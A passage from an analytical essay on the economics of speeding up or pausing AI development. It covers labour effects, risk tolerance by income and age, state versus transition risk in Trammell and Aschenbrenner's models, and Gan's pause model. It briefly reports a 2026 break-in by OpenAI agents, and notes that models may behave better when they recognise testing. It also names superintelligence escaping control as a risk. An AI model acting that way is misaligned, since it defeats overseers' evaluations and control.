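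The Philippines seems to be doing better. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry is still expanding. In 2025 it employed about 1.9 million people and earned 40 billion dollars, though entry-level work is a weak point. AI may even help such countries compete. Research cited in Fortune (2026) found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington thinks AI may be having a similar effect on labour, since companies can hire abroad more easily when language matters less.

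These reports don't necessarily conflict, because the Philippine figure includes information technology and other office services, and call-centre jobs could move from rich countries to the Philippines while the world total falls. The timing also doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline. But Revelio Labs notes that large operators already expect savings. One, TP, aims to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost-cutting, and the chief executive of another, TaskUs, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

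A drop of 5.3 percent is much smaller than the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and the overall effect of AI on employment still looks small. The call-centre data are more informative about what happens to people after they lose this kind of work. Economic models often let displaced workers move to whatever tasks remain. Most of the displaced call-centre workers did find other work, but usually not in the jobs where demand was growing.

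### Why the poor might accept more risk

In Jones's model of extinction risk, people who consume less accept more risk than rich people do, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth v = 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to the US average of about 40,000 dollars. So v is 6 for the average American and 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, the highest yearly extinction risk a person should accept is 10 percent divided by v.

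| Consumption | v at γ = 1 | Highest yearly risk | v at γ = 2 | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 5.3 | 1.9 percent | 2.5 | 4.0 percent |
| US average | 6.0 | 1.7 percent | 6.0 | 1.7 percent |
| Twice the US average | 6.7 | 1.5 percent | 13.0 | 0.8 percent |

At γ = 2, someone on half the average would accept more than twice the average person's risk and five times that of someone on double the average. The AI executives and investors who decide how fast to go are mostly very rich, so on this model they should be unusually cautious about their own lives. They may not be, because they receive a disproportionate share of their companies' profits and of the fame and influence that come from building AGI first.

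The result for the poor depends on whether they share in the growth. If average consumption grows by 10 percent a year but the consumption of people on half the average grows by only 3 percent, those people should accept a yearly risk of at most 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 percent, which is less than the average person would accept. Their own consumption has to grow by at least 4.2 percent a year for them to accept more risk than the average person. If their income doesn't grow and they gain nothing else, they shouldn't accept any extra risk.

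The formula also gives implausible results for the world's poorest people. With γ = 2, v is zero at about 5,700 dollars a year, a seventh of US consumption, which would mean that life at that level is no better than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives. Under log utility, which gives more sensible numbers, someone who consumes 2,000 dollars a year has a v of about 3 and would accept a yearly risk of 3.3 percent, twice the limit for the average American. So poorer people probably have more reason to gamble on growth they will share in, but we can't tell how much more from Jones's figures for γ = 2.

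### The old and the young

Who gains from an earlier launch depends heavily on age. An 80-year-old may not live to see a superintelligence that arrives in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old very likely will. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch if they consider only their own interests.

Under Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, as in his example. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. The formula probably understates the gap, because it assumes a person's chance of dying stays constant over time. A healthy 20-year-old's actual risk of death is already about as low as Bostrom assumes everyone's would be after a successful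 launch, so that person would lose almost nothing by waiting the first few years.

Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He expects the best wait to be shorter under this view, because the worst off have less to lose, more to gain and less time left. He gives no figures, but a simple example shows how this could work. If half the population has ten years left and the other half has 60, the wait that maximises total life expectancy is about 4.2 years. If the interests of those with ten years left count double, it falls to about 2.4 years.

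Who counts as worst off is open to dispute. An 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life, whereas a child who dies in a catastrophe loses nearly all of theirs. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. This view would give the young priority and favor a considerably longer wait. He rejects it, partly because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

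That is a good reason to take old people's interest in living longer seriously, but it doesn't show that they should have priority over children, who would also want those years. Old people benefit from faster AI progress only if the cures arrive in time. In his 2026 essay, Jones warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, since damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone hack a virology lab long before AI had transformed medicine. In that case, accelerating AI could expose old people to more danger without curing them.

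### Consent

A few companies and governments are deciding for everyone how fast to develop AI. Rollo (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, objects that technology elites are gambling with humanity's future "without our consent and without our interests in mind". Rollo sees this as an extreme result of pursuing growth for its own sake, but someone who wants faster growth can also believe that nobody has the right to impose a risk of death on 8 billion people to get it.

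Supporters of acceleration can reply that a pause also imposes harm without consent, because nobody would ask sick people whether they agreed to wait for a cure, or poor people whether they agreed to stay poor for longer. Häggström rejects requiring unanimous consent because it would amount to a ban, and a ban would not have unanimous consent either.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands unanimity, but the two choices still aren't equal, because people can vote to end a pause they regret, at least while their institutions still work, and nobody can reverse extinction. Deaths during a pause are also irreversible, though, so the people who would die have a claim to be heard along with those who fear a catastrophe.

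The median person in the world, who is a little over 30 and has perhaps 40 years left, would want the nine-year wait from Bostrom's main example. Someone with ten years left would want to wait only a few months. Majority rule would therefore lead to a later launch than giving priority to the old and sick. Surveys that ask only whether AI is moving too fast can't resolve this conflict, because the same answer implies very different sacrifices for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

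People might be more willing to agree to faster AI development if they could count on a share of the gains. For someone who owns no capital, a promise that growth will eventually reach everyone is worth much less than a legal claim to part of the income from AI. That claim would be most credible if governments established it while the owners of AI still needed other people's work.

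## Whether faster growth makes civilisation safer

The calculations so far assume a trade-off between speed and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this trade-off "typically illusory". They argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. If that holds for AI, then Δp in the test B > Δp × L is negative, and people who care mainly about future generations also have a reason to accelerate AI.

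### State risk and transition risk

Their argument, like Binder's rule for timing the launch of superintelligence, depends on how much of the danger is state risk rather than transition risk. Nuclear weapons are a state risk, because each year brings some chance that a country will use them, whether or not anyone invents anything new. A laboratory that makes a new virus to find out how it behaves creates a transition risk, which ends once the world survives the experiment.

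Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft in 2019 as a summer research fellow in Oxford, supervised by Trammell. In the comments on leopold's forum post about the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), riceissa compared state risk to crossing a street in ordinary rain, where people stay drier if they run, and transition risk to crossing through drops that hang motionless in the air, where people hit just as many at any speed.

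### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose all danger is state risk, so the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the total risk, X, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite the sum so that it runs over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Each level of technology adds risk equal to its hazard multiplied by the time people spend at that level, so doubling the speed halves the risk from every level.

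For example, if a stretch of technological development carries a catastrophe hazard of 0.2 percent a year and takes 100 years to cross, X is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. At double speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance falls to about 9.5 percent. The same reasoning works if the hazard rises as technology advances. Faster growth then brings the most dangerous levels of technology sooner, which looks reckless to people at the time, but it also shortens the time spent at those levels, which society would have had to pass through anyway.

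The result requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, humanity is doomed at any speed, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that outcome. A permanent speed-up can sometimes save an otherwise doomed civilisation. For example, suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the total future risk is 0.05 and the chance of survival is 95 percent. If technology instead grows by a fixed amount each year, the hazard falls so slowly that the total risk grows without limit, making eventual extinction certain.

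Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe if any constant risk of one remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. The theorem is about stopping forever, although 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treats it as an argument against technological pauses in general. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a permanently stagnant world would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, and a pause of a few years adds only a few years of exposure.

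### How wealth could buy safety

So far nothing shows that more advanced technology will be safer. If progress has mostly raised the hazard until now, speeding it up in the hope that the trend reverses is, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit, a "blind hope". They therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A now also stands for the most that people could consume, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning risky but profitable activities. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

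Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and technology doubles. If people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount, x halves and the hazard falls to 2 × ¼ = ½ of what it was. So if β is greater than α, a richer society can become safer without consuming less than it used to. If β is smaller, sacrifices can't offset the growing danger, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

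Richer societies would also want to buy more safety, because extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose. A planner should give up consumption until the last 1 percent sacrificed costs as much wellbeing as it saves by making catastrophe less likely. This gives

hazard = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where C is consumption, γ is the risk aversion coefficient and V is the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling and the hazard keeps falling as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, for instance, a fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves it.

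A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, so its hazard rises with its technology. Once it is rich enough, it starts making sacrifices for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first grows with a country's income and later shrinks. *Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's essay for general readers in Works in Progress, puts the present on the rising side. Faster growth shortens the time people spend near the peak. It also leads the model's planner to protect the future more carefully, even before the extra growth arrives, because people expect that future to be better. This holds even if the planner heavily discounts the future.

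### What the simulation implies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ set to 1.5, annual growth of 2 percent and a current hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises to just under 0.2 percent over roughly the next 25 years, then declines. The chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe is about 65 percent. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

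That is a small gain for ten years of progress, because most of the danger in the simulation comes after the peak. With these settings, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Riceissa noticed the long timescale in the 2019 draft, where faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years. A commenter called Alex HT replied that other settings would shorten the timescale to decades, but agreed that if AI causes a catastrophe within the next 50 to 100 years, the later benefits never arrive.

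People also give up consumption for this safety. The share of potential consumption they keep eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, so about 60 years after the peak they are giving up more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that progress lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They mention Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI regulation and say that their paper gives no reason for that opposition.

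The model's optimistic result also depends on γ being above 1, which they support with estimates from macroeconomics. Lashkari's estimates, based on what people pay for safety, imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. At γ = 0.5, with the other settings unchanged, growth would shorten civilisation's expected survival. The hazard would settle at 0.5 percent a year, leaving about 200 more years on average from then on, compared with about 1,000 if growth stopped and the hazard stayed at today's 0.1 percent.

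This makes the safety argument awkward to combine with the income argument. People are willing to pay for safety when γ is high, but further growth then adds little to their wellbeing. If γ is low, growth is very valuable, but people never buy enough safety to survive.

### Will anyone make the sacrifice?

The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period before lasting safety. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts this and argues that, without the hypothesis, a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing that risk. If the risk is 20 percent every century, civilisation can expect to last only about four more centuries, so there is much less future to save.

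*Summary* (Harris, 2023) reports that the philosopher considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 version the best argument for the hypothesis but has three objections to it. First, in that version the danger comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks, such as bioterrorism, seem to grow with technology itself. Second, more work on safety may not be enough to contain them. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, would probably also have military uses and might increase the danger. Third, even if the model is right about what people should do, they may not do it.

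Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer in a footnote that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The model does address the objection about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The worry about whether safety work can succeed is harder to dismiss. In the model, this depends on whether β is greater than α, and they assume it is. They list as a limitation that real policy may be far from optimal. In that case, they write, slowing down could be safer, but only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting richer sooner.

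The researcher Carl Shulman, whom another commenter quotes in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, thinks that assuming a single planner leaves out almost the whole problem. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. Real governments build weapons because they fear their rivals, and they don't stop when they get rich. The same fear could make companies and governments take risks with AI at any level of income. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the danger from AGI depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical matters.

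Experts also seem to think that AI could still be made much safer at a reasonable cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to compare business as usual with a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk. With those efforts, the expected chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with what people want) fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent. For competitive dynamics, it fell by 10 points to 7 percent. These catastrophes need not be existential, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.7 points from a ten-year leap. But a planner like the one in the model would already be making most of these efforts.

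### Would the danger fall if growth stopped?

Riceissa also questioned the claim that stagnation is deadly. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard would stay the same in Aschenbrenner's model, but riceissa expected it to drop sharply because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Ord estimated a roughly 19 percent chance of a human-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Riceissa calculated that removing advanced AI, unforeseen technologies and some of the risk from engineered pandemics would leave between 0.3 and 4 percent. Alex HT answered that even a 1 percent risk per century leads to extinction if it lasts long enough.

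Trammell agreed that the model was a simplification and that some danger comes from current experiments. But he pointed out that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies expected later in the century, so it is a poor guide to today's danger. He supposed that the present hazard is 1 percent per century and guessed that about 80 percent of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping growth would then lower the hazard only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

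This argument is a good answer to the claim that a frozen world would be almost perfectly safe. It gives much less support for going faster, because it puts most of the danger in technologies still to come. Suppose that developing them carries a one-time risk of 20 percent, after which the world is perfectly safe. A frozen world with a risk of 0.8 percent per century would take about 2,800 years to accumulate the same risk.

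A temporary pause would add far less risk still. On Trammell's numbers, waiting ten years would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The pause would improve the odds of survival if it cut the later 20 percent danger by that much. With the simulation's higher hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would have to cut the danger by about 0.8 percentage points. Either reduction would be easy to achieve if people used the time well, but a pause that left the later danger unchanged would only add risk.

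### When speed itself adds danger

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on how fast technology is advancing:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ measures how strongly speed raises the danger per year. Greater speed also shortens the dangerous period, so with x fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk from a stretch of technology by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1 the two effects cancel, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones's models implicitly assume ζ = 1. If ζ is 2, a stretch that carries a 9.5 percent risk at normal speed carries 18 percent at double speed. This could happen if, for example, researchers who run two dangerous experiments at once can't use what they learn from one to make the other safer.

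An ideal planner would respond to faster progress by spending more on safety, and in the model this changes the result a lot. Once the planner has started making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the formula overstates this effect because it assumes one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses can do this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

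The higher limit also applies only after safety spending has begun, and before that the limit is 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner doesn't start spending for another 25 years. Real societies already spend something, and they acknowledge that the sudden start is unrealistic. But their example doesn't show that speeding up today would be safe if ζ is above 1.

The 2024 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* mainly examined whether an acceleration lowers risk. The revision, dated 23 December 2025, examines which growth rate minimises total risk and finds that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. According to a passage from the revision quoted by 2PM, the safest growth rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace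 of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose that, at normal speed, a given amount of technological progress takes 20 years and carries 2 percentage points of state risk and 5 points of transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk and halves the transition risk.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
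| One quarter of normal | 8.0 points | 1.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Half of normal | 4.0 points | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 63 percent of normal | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Normal | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Double | 1.0 point | 10.0 points | 11.0 points |

The safest choice here is to slow down by about a third. If the transition risk at normal speed were only half a point, it would be safest to go twice as fast. Someone can therefore accept the whole theory and still think that AI is moving too quickly, because the theory doesn't estimate the size of the two risks.

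### Which kind of risk does AI pose?

AI poses both state risks and transition risks. Terrorists could use an existing model to design a weapon in any year that the model is available, which is a state risk. A superintelligence that seizes control soon after its launch is a transition risk. In their *Existential Risk and Growth* slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

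The newsletter Faster, Please! applies the 2024 draft to AI as if only state risk mattered. It argues that if making AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger, and that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". This would be right if the risk came from the time spent at each step, but not if it came from taking the step itself.

According to the same newsletter, Aschenbrenner thinks the main threat from AI is cheap and widespread access to new weapons of mass destruction, which fits the state-risk model fairly well. But he also warns that racing through a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, under pressure from international competition, would be extremely dangerous.

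### Speeding up AI alone

The argument about crossing dangerous levels quickly also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may improve safety more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Goff (2025), in *Scale and Existential Risk*, likewise notes that the model treats technology as a single thing and leaves out the choice of which technologies to develop first.

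Their counterexample shows that faster technological growth can reduce the chance of surviving forever to zero if safety measures don't speed up with it. In the example, safety measures depend only on time and divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while technology multiplies it by A. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is about 2 percent. If A instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the chance of surviving the first century is about 83 percent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 14 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

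AI resembles this example if making it safe takes time that faster progress can't replace. Riceissa cited two arguments of this kind. Wei Dai holds that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently gets less effort. Yudkowsky holds that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Alex HT replied that what matters is how much people spend on safety, not how many years they have, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra time. That warning is fair, but Amodei's plan for pacing covers how to use the time.

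Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued in the May 2026 Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* that existential risk depends on whether defences keep up with dangerous capabilities. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, but the benefits of safety work go largely to rivals and future generations. Companies therefore invest too much in capability and too little in defence, and Leigh concludes that the composition of growth matters as well as its speed.

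Supporters of acceleration can answer that AGI would speed up defence too. It could design vaccines, find software flaws before criminals do and help with its own safety research. This might make acceleration more balanced after AGI arrives, but it doesn't make developing AGI safe in the first place. AGI also wouldn't speed up everything equally, since clinical trials, new laws and treaties take much longer than new software.

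AGI might even end most state risk. In the discussion of Harris's summary, Wei Dai argued that a civilisation at the limits of technology could defend itself against every known danger and would have no new inventions to fear. Another commenter, titotal, called it wishful thinking to expect AI to remove nearly all risk forever, and calculated that if AGI only halved a 20 percent risk per century, civilisation could expect nine more centuries instead of four. If Wei Dai is right, each year of delay prolongs humanity's exposure to nuclear war and pandemics, but at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that adds only a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

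Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves recommend measures to reduce existential risk that are well targeted and do little harm to technological progress in general. A limit on the most advanced AI models is more targeted than a halt to all research. How much it would harm technological progress in general depends on how much other progress relies on those models, and Barnett and his critics disagree about that.

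## What slowing down would buy and what it would cost

If AI could prevent nearly every death, a year's delay would lead to about as many expected deaths as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. The case for speed is therefore strong only if waiting a year would reduce that risk by much less, such as a tenth of a point. How much waiting would reduce the risk depends mostly on how AI becomes safe, and partly on what rivals would do during that year.

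### Fixing faults after use, or doing research before the next step

Barnett expects AI to become safe in much the same way as aircraft and lifts did. Engineers didn't foresee every fault in these machines, but when some failed in use, they found out why and changed the designs. If AI is similar, researchers who hold back a model to study it will miss most of the faults its users would find, so delay will add little safety.

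The history of jet airliners partly supports him. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers learned to design against it. Engineers found the fault through use, but they fixed it while the authorities kept the Comet grounded, and the redesigned version didn't carry airline passengers until 1958.

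Learning from failures also requires people to survive them. After an airliner crashes, people who weren't on board can investigate and correct the design. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody left who could do that.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people need enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems they build won't destroy humanity. He expects AI to do much of the safety research, since human researchers are too few and too slow, but the AIs would need time as well. Some opponents of restraint admit that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, and Carlsmith writes that their plan in those scenarios amounts to dying.

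Amodei shares this view but also accepts part of Barnett's, because he thinks researchers learn far more from capable models than from weak ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether companies should keep making models more capable while researchers deal with the faults they have already found.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened in July 2026, when companies already had several years of experience with very large numbers of users. On Barnett's view, that experience should have made their newer models behave better. Experience with chatbots had apparently not prepared OpenAI for what many agents might do together, which is the kind of problem Carlsmith worries about. But people noticed the break-in, survived it and could study it, as Barnett would expect.

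One incident can't show whether newer models behave better, and even a full count of incidents could mislead. If agents did a hundred times as much work and misbehaved a tenth as often per task, there would be ten times as many incidents. Laboratory tests can hold the amount of work constant, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The July break-in is good evidence that experience hasn't removed dangerous behaviour, but Barnett's argument depends on how quickly such behaviour is becoming rarer, and the break-in is poor evidence of that.

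### What pacing could mean

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to do it. He takes it to mean choosing a speed for AI development, going faster when security is good and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions.

The forecasting group behind the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has made some of the most specific proposals. It lists four options:

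- Companies stop improving their most advanced models for a while and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve minimum shares of computing power for other uses, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- Companies do AI research only with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors enforce a limit on danger, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

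The AI Futures Project thinks that the limit on danger would probably be the best system, but that it needs more preparation and would be hard to run competently.

People can also want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* says the July letter from AI company employees makes three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building an option to slow down is a good response. Carlsmith calls building that option "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong.

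### A model of how much safety a delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates what such rules could achieve. He models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months.

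The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate is

hazard = (state risk + transition risk) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both risks. With 5 percent of computing power, safety research raises S by about 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

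Extra computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. If s is the share that safety research gets, it progresses at

½ + ½ × √(s / 5 percent)

times its usual speed. Giving it all the company's computing power, 20 times the usual share, makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the hazard from merely having the final model would be 57 times the cap, so S must reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. This takes 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The limit on delay allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12), so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

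That minimum leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan proposes a practical plan he calls "learn-then-replay". The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, and safety research gets the rest. Both promises hold if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

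Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The percentage is low because the services available later are so much better and more plentiful. The loss would feel larger than that, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. A government that shut off AI services for two and a half years would probably lose power before the benefits arrived.

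A milder plan is possible if safety research is as productive as the model assumes. The company spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives customers about 39 percent of its computing power. This reduces five-year value by 4.1 percent and two-year value by about half, and again leaves a risk of 8 percent. If the company instead paused and kept safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power, it would have to wait about three years to get the same result.

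### What nobody has measured

These percentages depend on judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months and the 75 percent risk, and are not estimates of the real danger. The main evidence for the productivity of safety research is also the project's judgment, that a good system of outside risk assessment would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that a year of safety research is valuable, because that belief is one of its inputs. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

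The model is more useful for showing how the answer changes with the assumptions. The next table uses Gan's formula to calculate how many percentage points of risk a 12-month pause at the start would remove at other levels of risk and productivity. It assumes that safety research keeps its usual share. The 5 and 10 percent rows match the medians in surveys of AI researchers, and the 0.38 percent row matches the estimate from people with a record of accurate forecasting.

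| Risk at full speed | Assumed productivity | Half of it | A fifth of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 35 | 18 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 percent | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 percent | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.38 percent | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If the risk is 5 percent, the pause removes the 0.8 points needed to make up for a year's deaths even if safety research is only a fifth as productive as Gan assumes. If the risk is 0.38 percent, the pause can't remove 0.8 points however productive the research is, because the total risk is smaller than that. A supporter of acceleration who thinks the danger is already very small therefore doesn't have to show that safety research is worthless, but one who accepts the AI researchers' medians does need to argue that a year of research would achieve very little.

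The formula also assumes that the danger ends once the final model exists, that companies follow the rules, and that a regulator can measure the hazard. The last assumption is a serious problem for any ceiling. If safety research were half as productive as expected, keeping to Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. If it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months. Under a rule that fixes shares of computing power instead, the delay is known in advance, but the risk could be much higher than anyone intended.

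### When to pause

In Gan's scenario, AI makes half of its capability gains in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger comes in those months. This favours an early pause, while the company's model is still fairly harmless and what researchers learn makes every later model safer. A month's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. After month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains in which researchers can apply what they learn.

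Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and pausing afterwards. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* considers a similar argument, that safety work is probably more useful just before people build the dangerous systems. Gan tests this idea by supposing that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to begin a year-long pause then moves from the first day to month 9, and the final risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this example, pausing at all reduces the risk by about 45 percentage points, and choosing the best moment reduces it by only 3 more.

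Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because a slower company spends more time with dangerous models. Gan finds that, in that case, minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do research with old models would raise it by 16.8.

A year-long pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this case, because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. Many people who worry about pauses fear this rush, which they call an overhang. The rush lowers risk in the model only because Gan assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubled the transition risk per month, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, the rush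 could make a pause harmful.

### Learning about harms while using a technology

Economists have studied the closely related question of how quickly society should adopt a technology whose harms aren't yet known. The answer depends on whether people learn about the harms by waiting or by using the technology.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models a society that can learn about a technology's risks by waiting. In the model, society should adopt a risky technology gradually and speed up as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. Faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption. If the possible damage rises with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster can also do more harm, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks first. A larger benefit from AI therefore does not always justify more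 speed, although supporters of acceleration usually assume that it does.

Joshua Gans (2025) studies learning by use, which is closer to Barnett's picture. If people discover a technology's harms only after they adopt it, they learn nothing by waiting and find problems sooner by adopting it faster. The argument is stronger if they can reverse the adoption, so it applies better to a customer service chatbot, which a company can switch off, than to a superintelligence that might resist.

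Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can't undo what it has already scaled up. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and it either bears too little of the harm or receives too much of the gain. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Under this limit, the regulator uses its own information to cap how far the technology may go in each period and revises the cap as it learns more, while the company is always free to go slower.

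In the model, a company stays below the limit because it has learned something bad or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later, whereas it may have one under other policies with the same guarantee. The result still holds if people can use the time to make the technology safer.

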